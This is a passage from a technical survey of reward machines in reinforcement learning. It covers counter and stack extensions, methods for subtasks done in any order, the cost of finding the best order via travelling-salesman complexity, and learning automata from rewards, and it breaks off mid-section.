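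Foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, can now write reward machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a task description and a picture of the environment, and it produced a reward machine, code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state. The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current state's instruction, so it can reuse what it learned from "pick up a blue key" when it has to pick up a red one.

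On three difficult puzzles with keys and doors, an agent with such a machine earned nearly the maximum reward, while agents trained without one made no progress. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, another agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The machines also gave rewards for intermediate steps, so these results don't show how much the memory contributed. In a separate test, an agent completed a new combination of familiar subtasks without further training, a kind of generalisation that Toro Icarte and colleagues had listed as an open problem. *RM-VLM* (2026) also starts from descriptions in ordinary language and connects the machine's events to images.

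Other researchers have adapted reward machines to random transitions, teams of agents and environments that the agent can only partly observe. Numeric, agenda and coupled reward machines are variants for tasks whose subtasks can be done in any order.

### Goals that need unlimited memory

A reward machine can track only goals that sort histories into finitely many groups under the Myhill–Nerode test. These are the goals that regular expressions can describe, and computer scientists call the corresponding sets of sequences regular languages.

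Unlimited counting is therefore outside this class. Suppose an agent has to visit A some number of times, then visit B, and then visit C exactly as many times as it visited A. Computer scientists write this as AᴺBCᴺ. Each number of visits to A requires a different number of visits to C, so each needs its own memory state. Because the number of visits to A has no limit, no finite number of states is enough.

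Retracing a path is also outside the class. Suppose an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. Each outward route has a different correct way back, so each needs its own memory state. With four directions, there are up to 4ⁿ routes of n moves.

If an episode has a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible histories, so a large enough reward machine can handle either goal. For at most ten visits to A, the counting goal needs 21 non-terminal states, with 11 to count the visits to A so far and 10 to count the remaining visits to C. Retracing up to ten moves could take about 2.8 million states. All the experiments described below have limits of some kind, so a suitable reward machine exists for each, and the remaining question is how large it would have to be.

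### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds k counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a whole number that can't go below zero. A transition depends on the machine state, the latest events and whether each counter is zero. The machine can't directly test whether a counter holds some other value, such as 7. Each transition gives the next machine state, a reward and an amount to add to or subtract from each counter. The machine can also make a transition without waiting for an event.

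The goal AᴺBCᴺ needs one counter and two non-terminal states, however large N is. Here is a successful run with N = 2.

| Event | Machine state afterwards | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Counting visits to A | 0 | |
| A | Counting visits to A | 1 | 0 |
| A | Counting visits to A | 2 | 0 |
| B | Counting down visits to C | 2 | 0 |
| C | Counting down visits to C | 1 | 0 |
| C | End | 0 | 1 |

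The agent's combined state now includes the environment state, the machine state and the value of every counter. If an episode lasts at most H steps and each step adds at most d to a counter, no counter can exceed M = H × d. With k counters, there are at most |S| × |U| × (M + 1)ᵏ combined states. For 25 cells, two machine states and 100 steps that each add at most one to a counter, the maximum is 5,050 combined states with one counter and 510,050 with two.

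A machine with two counters can, in principle, carry out any computation, because each counter can store an arbitrarily large number and the machine can use that number to encode other information. Counting reward automata can therefore express any goal that a computer program can check.

Bester and colleagues tested the automata on a grid of letters, where the agent had to follow the pattern AᴺBCDᴺ. They adapted the counterfactual method so that each real step updates the table for every combination of machine state and counter value. Across 40 trials, the agent with a counter needed fewer steps of experience than agents with reward machines. However, it trained once for all values of N, while the other agents had a separate reward machine for each value and had to learn a new policy each time. A single larger reward machine, with one state per combination, would have given an agent the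 same table to fill and the same counterfactual updates. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of sharing experience between values of N, not that a counter leaves less to learn.

The counters do make the automaton much easier to write. In another task, the agent had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed two counters and three non-terminal states, however many letters there were. The equivalent reward machine grew with the maximum number of letters, and the researchers had to write complex programs to generate it.

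### Adding a stack

Counters are awkward for retracing a route, because the agent has to remember the order of its moves. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can read, add to and remove from only at the top.

A pushdown reward machine adds a set Γ of stack symbols and a starting symbol to the usual parts of a reward machine. Each transition depends on the machine state, the latest events and the top stack symbol. It gives the next machine state, a reward and a sequence of symbols to replace the top one. If the sequence is empty, the machine removes the top symbol. As with counters, some transitions can happen without an event. The machine must be deterministic, so at most one transition is possible at any point.

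The maze task has a short grammar, where u, d, l and r are moves up, down, left and right, t is the treasure and x is the exit:

S → P x

P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

Each rule for P except the last pairs a move on the way out with the opposite move on the way back. Starting from P, we can write u P d, then u r P l d, and finally u r t l d. The agent goes up and right, finds the treasure, and returns by going left and down.

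The pushdown reward machine adds each outward move to the stack. On the way back, the agent must make the opposite of the move on top, and the machine then removes that move from the stack.

| Move | Stage | Stack, top symbol first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Going out | Empty |
| Up | Going out | Up |
| Right, reaching the treasure | Coming back | Right, up |
| Left | Coming back | Up |
| Down, reaching the exit | Finished | Empty |

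A stack is more powerful than one counter but less powerful than two. Pushdown reward machines use a stack to track goals in the class of deterministic context-free languages, which includes nested patterns like this one.

In principle, two counters can also store a route. Varricchione and colleagues' counting automaton for the maze stores the route as a base-4 number, with one digit per move, from 0 to 3 depending on the direction. A move to the right at step 10 adds 3 × 4¹⁰, or about 3.1 million. Each transition can add only a fixed amount, so recording that one move takes a very large number of transitions.

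### How much of the stack does the agent need to see?

If the agent's policy can depend on the whole stack, the number of possible stacks grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Let n be the number of steps and m the largest number of symbols that one transition can add. Let e be the largest number of extra transitions that add symbols between one event and the next. The stack then grows by at most m(e + 1) symbols per step, so its height is at most nm(e + 1). The number of possible stacks is at most

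1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|^(nm(e+1))

With two or more symbols, this sum grows in proportion to its last term, |Γ|^(nm(e+1)). With one symbol, a stack is a counter with nm(e + 1) + 1 possible values.

Varricchione and colleagues also consider policies with access to only the top k symbols. The number of possible views is then 1 + |Γ| + … + |Γ|ᵏ, which grows in proportion to |Γ|ᵏ and doesn't depend on the length of the episode. The maze has four symbols and each step adds at most one, so m = 1 and e = 0.

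| Steps | Whole stack | Top two symbols | Top symbol only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,365 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 21 | 5 |
| 20 | About 1.5 trillion | 21 | 5 |

The agent needs only the top symbol to act optimally in the maze. On the way out, it should take the shortest route to the treasure, whatever moves it has already made. On the way back, the top symbol determines its next move.

Varricchione and colleagues give a general condition under which the best policy that sees only the top k stack symbols is as good as the best policy that sees the whole stack. The condition is that any two combined states with the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions.

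This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose two agents are on their way back through the same cell of the maze with the same top symbol, but one took a long detour near the start. That agent has further to go, so with γ below 1 its state has a lower value, and the condition fails. But both agents should make the same move, and the proof requires only that the best action is the same.

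Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation, because the paper's method first solves the version of the problem with the whole stack, which is what the designer wants to avoid. Reasoning about the task directly is often easier, as with the maze.

Even when seeing the top k symbols of the stack is enough to act optimally, Q-learning may fail to find an optimal policy. When the machine removes a symbol, what the agent sees next depends on a part of the stack that was hidden from it, so the agent's view doesn't have the Markov property. Varricchione and colleagues note that only an agent that sees the whole stack is certain to learn an optimal policy in the limit.

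Some tasks do require the agent to see deeper into the stack. In one test, there were one to five paint stains, each represented by a symbol on the stack, and the agent had to request enough soap to clean them all. Requesting i units carried a penalty of i/(i + 1), so the agent got the smallest penalty by requesting exactly as many units as there were stains. An agent that saw only the top two symbols couldn't distinguish two stains from five. The researchers trained five agents, each able to see a different number of symbols from one to five, and only the one that saw all five learned to act optimally.

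### What happened in the experiments

The maze experiments compared two agents with stacks and two with counters. The table shows which agents learned the task in mazes of three sizes.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stack, all symbols | Yes | No | No |
| Counters | Yes | No | No |
| Counters with counterfactual updates | No | No | No |

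Counterfactual updates made matters worse here, because the agent had to update its table for an exponentially large number of counter values. Episodes also had a limit on computing time, which probably cut many of them short for both agents with counters. The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned to fetch several treasures in both a 10 × 10 and a 20 × 20 maze, while the agent that saw the whole stack didn't learn the task in either maze.

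Stacks had no such advantage on a counting task in the grid of letters. The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack and the agent that combined a counter with counterfactual updates performed best, with similar results. The agent that saw the whole stack and the agent that used a counter without counterfactual updates improved only towards the end of training.

In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, the stack listed the kinds of places to visit. Varricchione and colleagues trained some agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. Agents that used a hierarchical method and saw only the top one or two symbols of the stack learned to complete all eight. Agents that saw the same symbols but used ordinary Q-learning improved, but did not consistently complete all eight. A policy that depends only on the top of the stack can work for longer lists than the agent has practised on.

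The last experiment compared a pushdown reward machine with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. The agent touched eight numbered balls. Then, going through those numbers in reverse order, it had to touch one of two other balls for each odd number and the other for each even number. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the machine completed the task consistently from about the 20th training episode. The recurrent network never learned it. The machine had an advantage because its designer had already decided what to store and when to use it.

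### Short descriptions of large memories

Other ways of making the machine more expressive have the same effect on its size. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that can store numbers in variables and compare them. Suppose an agent sees A some number of times and then B, and must go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. A reward machine needs M separate branches for this task, while the same short program in the new language works for every M. But the agent's state still includes the stored number. Donnelly and colleagues give the number of combined states as |S| × |W|, where W is the set of all forms the program can take as events arrive. W can be infinite, and Q-learning with a table then loses its guarantee, so they used only tasks with a finite W.

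They also tested an agent that couldn't see the current form of the program that keeps track of the past. Even on a task with one fixed sequence of four letters, the agent failed to learn reliably in 1,000 episodes, but it succeeded when it could see the program's current form.

Machines that call other machines can be smaller still. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) describes a crafting task in which the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather. No machine can call itself, even indirectly, so these hierarchies can express only what ordinary reward machines can. However, an equivalent single machine can have exponentially more states.

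In all these cases, a richer machine describes the goal more briefly, but the policy must still distinguish just as many situations unless it can ignore part of the record. An agent that learns one way to make paper and uses it for every task that needs paper ignores which machine made the call. In the maze, the machine needs the whole route to judge whether the agent has retraced it, but the agent needs only the last move it hasn't yet reversed.

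## Can the growth be avoided when subtasks may be done in any order?

To keep track of twenty errands that can be done in any order, a robot needs more than a million memory states, and it may have to try a great many orders to find the best one. But the way to the post room is the same whichever other errands are done, so the robot shouldn't have to relearn it for each memory state. Levina and colleagues use this to reduce how much an agent has to learn.

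### Three reward machines for one delivery task

The paper's running example is a grid with two boxes and a station. The agent picks up a box by entering its cell, can carry only one box at a time, and has to bring both to the station. It receives a reward of 1 when it finishes and 0 before that.

A person would probably describe this task as fetching a box, taking it to the station, and repeating until none are left, without listing the boxes. A numeric reward machine represents it the same way, with one state for fetching, one for carrying, and a variable that counts the boxes still to collect. It therefore has two non-terminal states however many boxes there are. But the agent can't learn from this machine directly, because the "fetching" state covers both the first trip and the last, which have different values.

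A program therefore expands the numeric machine into an ordinary reward machine. With two boxes, this has seven non-terminal states:

- one for the start
- two for carrying the first box, depending on which box it is
- two for having delivered the first box, depending on which box is left
- two for carrying the last box, depending on which box it is.

The last two states are equivalent because in both the agent only has to reach the station. An agenda reward machine merges them. It labels each state with the number of transitions so far, the set of boxes still to collect (the agenda) and the current objective, and combines states that have the same label.

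A coupled reward machine then splits each state where the agent has a choice into one state per available box. At the start, the agent is in both the "fetch box 1" and "fetch box 2" states. Splitting adds states, but each state has exactly one subtask, and all states with the same subtask can share a policy.

The table gives the number of non-terminal states for longer lists. It assumes that the ordinary machine always has a separate state for each order of collection, as it does with two boxes.

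| Boxes | Ordinary machine | Agenda machine | Coupled machine | Different subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 531 | 62 | 111 | 6 |
| 8 | 178,881 | 510 | 1,279 | 9 |
| 20 | About 10¹⁹ | 2,097,150 | 11,534,335 | 21 |

The last column counts one subtask for each box and one for going to the station.

### One policy for each subtask

QCoRM, Levina and colleagues' form of Q-learning for coupled reward machines, learns one low-level policy for each subtask. On a 10 × 10 grid with eight boxes and four possible moves, these policies need 9 × 400 = 3,600 table entries, while ordinary Q-learning with the agenda machine needs 510 × 400 = 204,000. Each step the agent takes also updates the policies for all the boxes it could be fetching, so it learns something about reaching box 2 while on its way to box 1.

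A high-level policy chooses the order. For each machine state u, the agent keeps an estimate η(u) of how many steps it will take to finish the whole task from there. After each episode, it updates the estimate for every machine state it visited:

η(u) ← η(u) + α [K − η(u)]

Here K is the number of steps the agent took from u to the end. When it has a choice, the agent usually picks the subtask with the lowest estimate but sometimes explores another. In the two-box example, the estimates are 12 steps for starting with box 1 and 10 for starting with box 2, so the agent fetches box 2 first.

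As in Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method, each low-level policy would normally get more reward by finishing its subtask quickly, even if this made the whole task slower. QCoRM therefore reduces the final reward for a subtask when the whole episode took longer than the best ones so far, or when the subtask finished sooner than it does in the best episodes. Let δ be the larger of these two differences, in steps. If ordinary steps give zero reward and the full final reward is 1, the agent receives 1 when δ = 0 and γ^(δ+1) otherwise.

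Suppose an agent has to touch several moving balls. It can reach the first in three steps at full speed, or brake and reach it in five. Braking makes the whole episode two steps shorter. Let γ be 0.9. With a fixed reward of 1, full speed is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and braking is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the agent learns not to brake. With QCoRM's reward, full speed has δ = 2 and is worth 0.9³ × 0.9² = 0.59, so the agent prefers braking. The agent doesn't know the episode's length until the end, so it stores the steps that completed subtasks and learns from them afterwards.

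### Results in four domains

Levina and colleagues compared QCoRM with ordinary Q-learning on the combined states, counterfactual updates (CRM), the hierarchical method for reward machines, and DiRL. DiRL is an earlier method that represents a task as a graph, learns a policy for each edge, and then looks for the best path. They used ten random seeds and limited each run to a million steps or 40 hours.

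| Domain | Task | QCoRM | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery grid | Fetch 2 to 8 boxes | Optimal with two boxes and with eight | CRM learned more slowly; the hierarchical method was fastest with two boxes but failed with eight |
| Office grid | Take coffee to 2 to 6 offices | Better than CRM | The hierarchical method settled on worse policies; DiRL failed with six offices |
| Water | Touch 2 to 5 moving balls | Fastest | CRM came second; the hierarchical method and DiRL settled on worse policies |
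| HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot | Reach 3 or 4 positions | Reached all four | CRM was faster at first with three positions; no other method managed four |

Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes. The duplicated states caused this more than the task itself did, since CRM with the agenda machine could still handle eight boxes. CRM was also at a disadvantage in this domain because it could use each real step for fewer machine states. Boxes disappear from the grid once the agent collects them, so the agent can't imagine collecting them again.

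QCoRM's running time grew in proportion to the number of subtasks, while the running times of CRM and the hierarchical method grew exponentially because both simulate experience for every machine state.

The researchers also tested QCoRM with a fixed reward for each subtask instead of one that depends on episode length. In Water, this version converged to worse policies. In HalfCheetah, the robot ran to the leftmost position without slowing down, which made the rest of the task take longer.

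### How much did the order matter?

In the delivery task, the length of the route depends only on which box the agent fetches first. The agent returns to the station after every box, so each later box adds one round trip, whenever the agent fetches it. Eight boxes allow 40,320 possible orders, but at most eight different route lengths. The eight-box result is therefore good evidence that QCoRM can handle many machine states, but weak evidence that it can find the best of thousands of orders.

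In HalfCheetah, the positions lie along a line and the robot can't get past one without reaching it, so at most 6 of the 24 orders are possible. Water is a harder test because the best order depends on how the balls move, but it has at most five balls, so there are at most 120 orders.

The table of η values can also become very large. It has one entry for each state of the coupled machine, or 1,279 entries for eight boxes and about 11.5 million for 20. An agent that takes a million steps can't visit all 11.5 million. Levina and colleagues acknowledge that the table can grow but point out that each update changes only one number.

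Finally, the estimate η(u) depends on the machine state but not on the agent's position. This works in the delivery task because the agent always chooses its next box either at the station or at its starting point, which is the same in every episode. If it started each episode in a random cell, the best first box would depend on the cell, but the agent would have only one estimate per box, averaged over all starting points. Keeping a separate estimate for each cell would solve this, but could make the table up to 100 times larger.

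### When one policy per subtask is not enough

If an agent always starts in the same state and its moves always work as intended, it can settle on one order for the subtasks. If each subtask also occurs only once, the same subtasks always remain after it, so the agent needs only one way of doing it. In less predictable settings, the best way to do a subtask can depend on which others remain.

Suppose a robot starts in cell 5 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. There are coffee machines in cells 0 and 10, and offices in cells 1 and 9. Both offices should get coffee each morning, but a colleague has already served one of them, chosen at random. If the office in cell 1 still needs coffee, the robot should use the machine in cell 0, which takes 5 + 1 = 6 steps. Using the machine in cell 10 would take 5 + 9 = 14 steps.

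A single policy for "get coffee" takes only the robot's cell as input, so it can't choose a coffee machine based on which office remains. The robot then takes 10 steps on average instead of 6. QCoRM's reward can't fix this because it changes the value of each route but not the policy's input.

Sometimes the wrong choice makes the task impossible. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on its instructions. One-way conveyor belts lead to two rooms with parcels, but only one of the rooms has the right tool. A method that considers only the first subtask, "pick up a parcel", can succeed at most 50% of the time.

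Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for systems of this kind. A policy is recursively optimal if each part is as good as possible given the policies of the subtasks it uses. It is hierarchically optimal if it is the best overall policy that the division into subtasks allows. Dietterich's method aims only for recursive optimality, because an agent can then learn each subtask without considering its context, and can reuse it elsewhere.

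A designer can put some of the context back by giving a subtask an extra input. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the example of choosing an exit. If the "leave" subtask takes the destination as an input, the agent can be hierarchically optimal and leave by the exit that makes the whole journey shortest. In the corridor, the extra input is the office that still needs coffee, which gives two versions of "get coffee". In the worst case, the best way to do a subtask depends on the whole set of remaining subtasks, so the agent needs a version for each set and the exponential growth returns.

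### Building only the states the agent reaches

A robot that does 20 errands passes through only 21 of the 1,048,576 memory states on any one day. Creating states only as they come up, as Brafman and colleagues do, therefore saves a lot of work. But a policy learned from earlier days also has to work in states the robot has never visited.

Abate and colleagues' method, SemLTL, gives each automaton state a label that describes what the agent still has to do. The label is usually a temporal formula. For example, the goal F post ∧ F coffee becomes F coffee once the robot has collected the post. The method computes each new label from the old one and the latest event, so it never has to build the whole automaton. (Goals that require something to happen infinitely often need a second formula in the label.)

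The program then converts the label into numbers for a neural network. One number measures how close the formula is to being satisfied. To calculate it, the program treats each temporal part of the formula as a separate yes-or-no variable and finds the share of combinations that make the formula true. This share is 1 in 32 when five errands remain and 1 in 16 when four remain. The network receives the change in this share that each possible event would cause, so it can recognise useful events even in a formula it was not trained on.

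This measure covers only the next event, so a second set of numbers estimates which events will matter after each possible next event. In the conveyor task, the robot can use these numbers to determine which tool it will need after the parcel. The robot learned the optimal policy with these numbers, but succeeded only half the time without them.

Abate and colleagues trained a single policy on many goals and tested it on new ones without further training. They compared it with LTL2Action and DeepLTL. LTL2Action also updates the formula step by step, but gives the network the formula's grammatical structure. DeepLTL builds the whole automaton and searches all its successful paths. The table shows average results on a 7 × 7 grid of letters.

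| Goals | States in the automaton | States built | SemLTL success | LTL2Action success | DeepLTL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small goals from earlier work | 9 | 4.1 | 98% | 67% | 98% |
| Sequences with different letters to avoid at each stage | 233 | 5.4 | 99% | 57% | Timed out |
| A target, with eight rules for reacting to events | 300 | 2.8 | 100% | 74% | Timed out |
| Sequences with one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 6.8 | 91% | 12% | Timed out |

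DeepLTL timed out when it couldn't produce its first action within ten minutes. On one group of goals in a second environment, it succeeded slightly more often than SemLTL (98% versus 93%).

None of the three larger groups is just a list of errands that can be done in any order. The group with eight rules is the closest, because each rule can give the agent a new task. But the agent needed only 2.8 states on average, so most of those tasks probably never arose. The table also shows only whether the agent succeeded, and an agent can finish every errand while taking a very long route.

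The numerical labels can be misleading too. The goal "visit A eventually, but never visit A" is impossible, yet it gets the same score as a goal with two ordinary parts. Abate and colleagues accept this because the score is quick to compute and works well for the formulas people use in practice.

### Combining skills the agent already has

An agent can also handle new goals by combining old ones. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this for goals of reaching certain places. Their agent learns an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s when the agent is heading for place g. During training, the agent receives a large penalty if it ends up at any other goal place, so it learns the way to every place and not just the nearest. It can then combine two tasks, A and B, without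 further learning:

- A or B: take the larger of the two values for each s, g and a.
- A and B: take the smaller.
- Not A: add the values for "every place is good" and "no place is good", then subtract the values for A.

In a grid with four rooms, the agent learned two tasks: reach either of the top rooms, and reach either of the left rooms. By combining these, it could work out how to reach any chosen set of rooms, for a total of 16 tasks. In general, K suitable base tasks are enough for 2^(2ᴷ) combinations.

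Two value functions are enough for any number of places. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that an agent needs only the values for "every place is good" and "no place is good". For any new task, the agent copies values from the first function for the places that are good in that task, and from the second for all other places.

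In this algebra, "and" means reaching a single place that satisfies both conditions, rather than doing two errands, so "post and coffee" is impossible if the post and the coffee are in different cells. The agent still needs something to record which errands it has done. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe an extension called Skill Machines, in which a reward machine keeps this record and each of its states specifies a combination of skills.

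For a list of errands, each state could use the combination "go to any cell with an unfinished errand". The robot would then need no extra learning for any of the 2ᵏ states, but it would always go to the nearest unfinished errand, which isn't always best. For example, if the robot is in a corridor with errands one cell to its right, two cells to its left and five cells to its right, always choosing the nearest takes 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 steps, while going left first takes 2 + 7 = 9.

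These rules for combining tasks also assume that every action has a predictable result. Suppose a lift takes a robot to floor A or floor B at random in one step, while the stairs to either floor take ten steps. If the robot has to reach a particular floor, it should take the stairs, but if either floor will do, it should take the lift. Choosing the larger of the values for A and B leads to the stairs, because the lift is a bad choice for each floor separately. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, with n places, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 sets of acceptable places can require a different best action. In their experiments with 16 rooms, the combined policies stayed close to optimal when the agent rarely slipped, but fell further behind as slips became more common.

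Options, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999, are a way to chain skills over time. An option, such as "walk to the post room", is a policy with rules for where it can start and when it stops. The agent can choose an option as if it were a single long action. Dietterich notes that an agent learning to choose among a fixed set of options will converge to the best policy those options allow.

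With one option per errand, the robot chooses what to do only at the start and after each errand, instead of at every step. But the best choice still depends on where it is and which errands are left. For 20 errands, there are about 10.5 million such situations.

### What does the best order cost?

If the robot has to return to its starting point, finding the best order is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through n places given the distances between them. The problem is NP-hard with or without the return trip, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is consistent with QCoRM's guarantee of finding an optimal policy, because the guarantee doesn't limit how long learning may take.

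The obvious method is to compare all n! orders. Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much faster one in 1962, which Dallant and Kozma (2026), in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*, explain. Let D(S, c) be the length of the shortest route that begins at the starting point, visits exactly the places in S and ends at c. Then

D(S, c) = min [D(S without c, c′) + distance from c′ to c]

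where the minimum is over all other places c′ in S. The algorithm begins with the smallest sets and works up to the full one. It can ignore every route except the shortest for each S and c, because all routes that have visited the same places and ended at the same point have the same options from then on.

Different histories can share a memory state for the same reason. Grouping routes by the set of places visited still leaves exponentially many cases, but far fewer than there are orders. The method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n places.

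| Errands | Possible orders | Steps with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 800 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 9.7 × 10¹¹ |

At a billion steps a second, dynamic programming finds the best order for 20 errands in about 0.4 seconds. Checking every order, at a billion orders a second, would take 77 years.

No known general method for ordinary computers has a running time that grows more slowly than 2ⁿ, and Dallant and Kozma call finding one "a notorious open problem". According to *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), researchers have proved that no faster method exists within a mathematical model that covers many dynamic programming algorithms, but other kinds of algorithm might still do better. *Improved Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (2026) describes an earlier quantum algorithm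 that runs in about 1.73ⁿ time, which is still exponential.

Finding the best order by dynamic programming takes much more memory than following it. The table for 20 errands can have about 21 million entries, while the robot can follow a chosen order just by counting the errands it has done.

A planner can use less storage by running for longer. One method tries every way of splitting the places into a first and a second half, then does the same within each half. It needs only polynomial storage but takes about 4ⁿ steps. Dallant and Kozma found a compromise that uses about 1.41ⁿ storage and 2.53ⁿ time. For 20 places, ignoring smaller factors, it uses about a thousandth of the storage of standard dynamic programming and takes about a hundred times as long.

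A learning agent can also learn how to reach each errand separately from choosing their order. If the travel time between two errands depends only on where they are, the agent can learn one policy per errand, measure the travel times and give them to a route planner. For 20 errands and a starting point, it needs only 210 travel times if each route takes equally long in both directions. The agent then doesn't have to learn a value for each subset of errands. This doesn't work for the moving balls in Water, where the time between two balls depends on when the agent sets off and how fast it is moving.

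### Settling for a good order

A planner can avoid the exponential growth if it accepts a route that may be somewhat longer than the best one. When no detour is shorter than the direct route, as is always true of shortest-path distances, polynomial-time algorithms are guaranteed to find a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reports that the best known guarantee improves on this factor by only about 10⁻³⁴.

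Gupta and colleagues improve the guarantee for the special case where the places are all the points of a network and each link has length 1. A cleaning robot that has to visit every cell of a building faces this case. Their algorithm finds a route at most 89/64, or about 1.39, times the best length, which is the first improvement on 1.4 in 14 years. The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a robot with errands in only some of the cells.

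Such guarantees also have a limit. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee a route less than 111/110 times the best length, or within about 0.9% of it, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every set of distances unless P = NP. Nobody knows where the best achievable guarantee lies between about 0.9% and just under 50%.

These are worst-case limits, and many real problems are much easier. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a computer found an optimal walking tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. Standard dynamic programming would need more than 10¹²⁰ steps. The university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a far larger tour, also proven to be the shortest possible. However, proofs at this scale can take a lot of computation. Cook, Espinoza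 and colleagues used 250 years of computer time to find the shortest tour of 49,687 British pubs.

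## Can an agent learn what it needs to remember?

So far, a person has supplied the agent's memory, either as a reward machine or as a formula that a program can translate into one. That person already knew that the coffee reward depends on requests. Without this help, the agent has only a record of what it did and when it received a reward, and it has to learn from that record which past events affected the reward.

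### Learning an automaton from rewards

By the Myhill–Nerode test, two histories need separate memory states if the same continuation leads to different rewards. But a learning agent can try only some of the possible continuations. It may find one that proves two histories differ, but if it finds none, an untried continuation could still reveal a difference.

Gaon and Brafman built an early method on this idea by combining ordinary reinforcement learning with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* requires a way to check whether a given history ends in a reward and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The agent checks the first by trying to act out the history. It checks the second by comparing the automaton's predictions with everything it experiences until it finds a mistake.

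For the coffee goal, L* first checks the shortest histories. Neither "desk" nor "coffee" ends in a reward, so it proposes an automaton with one state that never gives a reward. Then the robot happens to visit the desk and deliver coffee, and it receives a reward that the automaton didn't predict. The automaton treated "desk" as equivalent to having done nothing, but delivering coffee next earns a reward only after the desk visit. L* therefore gives "desk" its own state and adds "then deliver coffee" to its list of tests.

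| History | Reward at the end? | Reward if the robot then delivers coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | No |
| Coffee | No | No |
| Desk | No | Yes |
| Desk, coffee | Yes | No |
| Desk, coffee, coffee | No | No |

The first, second and last rows match, so they share a state, and the automaton has three states. Earlier, one bit was enough for this goal because the reward depended on a move between memory states. Here the automaton attaches the reward to a state, so it needs an extra state for "just delivered".

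Gaon and Brafman proved that this method reaches an optimal policy in the limit if a finite automaton can determine the reward, the agent keeps trying every action, and the underlying learning algorithm would converge given the right states. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying to act out each history until it succeeds. In their experiments, the agent gave up after a fixed number of attempts and assumed the answer was no, so L* could receive wrong answers.

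A second algorithm, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), works with whatever histories the agent has already collected. It arranges them in a tree with a separate state for each distinct beginning of a history, then merges states that don't contradict each other. Each merge is a guess about histories the agent hasn't tried, and a wrong guess early on can ruin the final automaton. Finding the right automaton from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard, so the algorithm uses rules of thumb to choose its merges.

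Neither algorithm was better on every task. L* did much better on a task with about four buttons and no map, where one reward required pressing button 1 four times in a row and then button 3. An agent can easily act out any history in that task. Agents without memory earned nothing because they settled on pressing a single button.

The harder test was a 5 by 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to pick, where a move went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When the agent earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning every stain, EDSM combined with R-Max came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps. R-Max needed about 2 million steps when it was given the correct automaton. L* failed because the agent could rarely reproduce the histories that L* needed to test. But when the reward required two moves to the right just before picking fruit, L* found the optimal policy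 after about 10 million steps and EDSM got stuck.

None of the agents that had to learn an automaton found the best policy when there were two history-dependent rewards at once. An agent that has found one rewarded sequence tends to repeat it, so it gathers little evidence about any other. Ordinary exploration makes an agent try every action in every state, but here the agent also has to try many different sequences.

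### Finding a hidden cause

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with a case where the past changes what happens next, while the reward depends only on the present. In its main example, an agent treats a patient on a 5 by 5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine cell. At first, the patient's symptoms get worse on 75% of steps. If the agent visits sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, even with detours in between, the symptoms permanently switch to improving on 75% of steps. Medicine helps at once, but a second dose too soon ends the episode. The agent sees the symptoms, but nobody tells it about the switch or the sequence.

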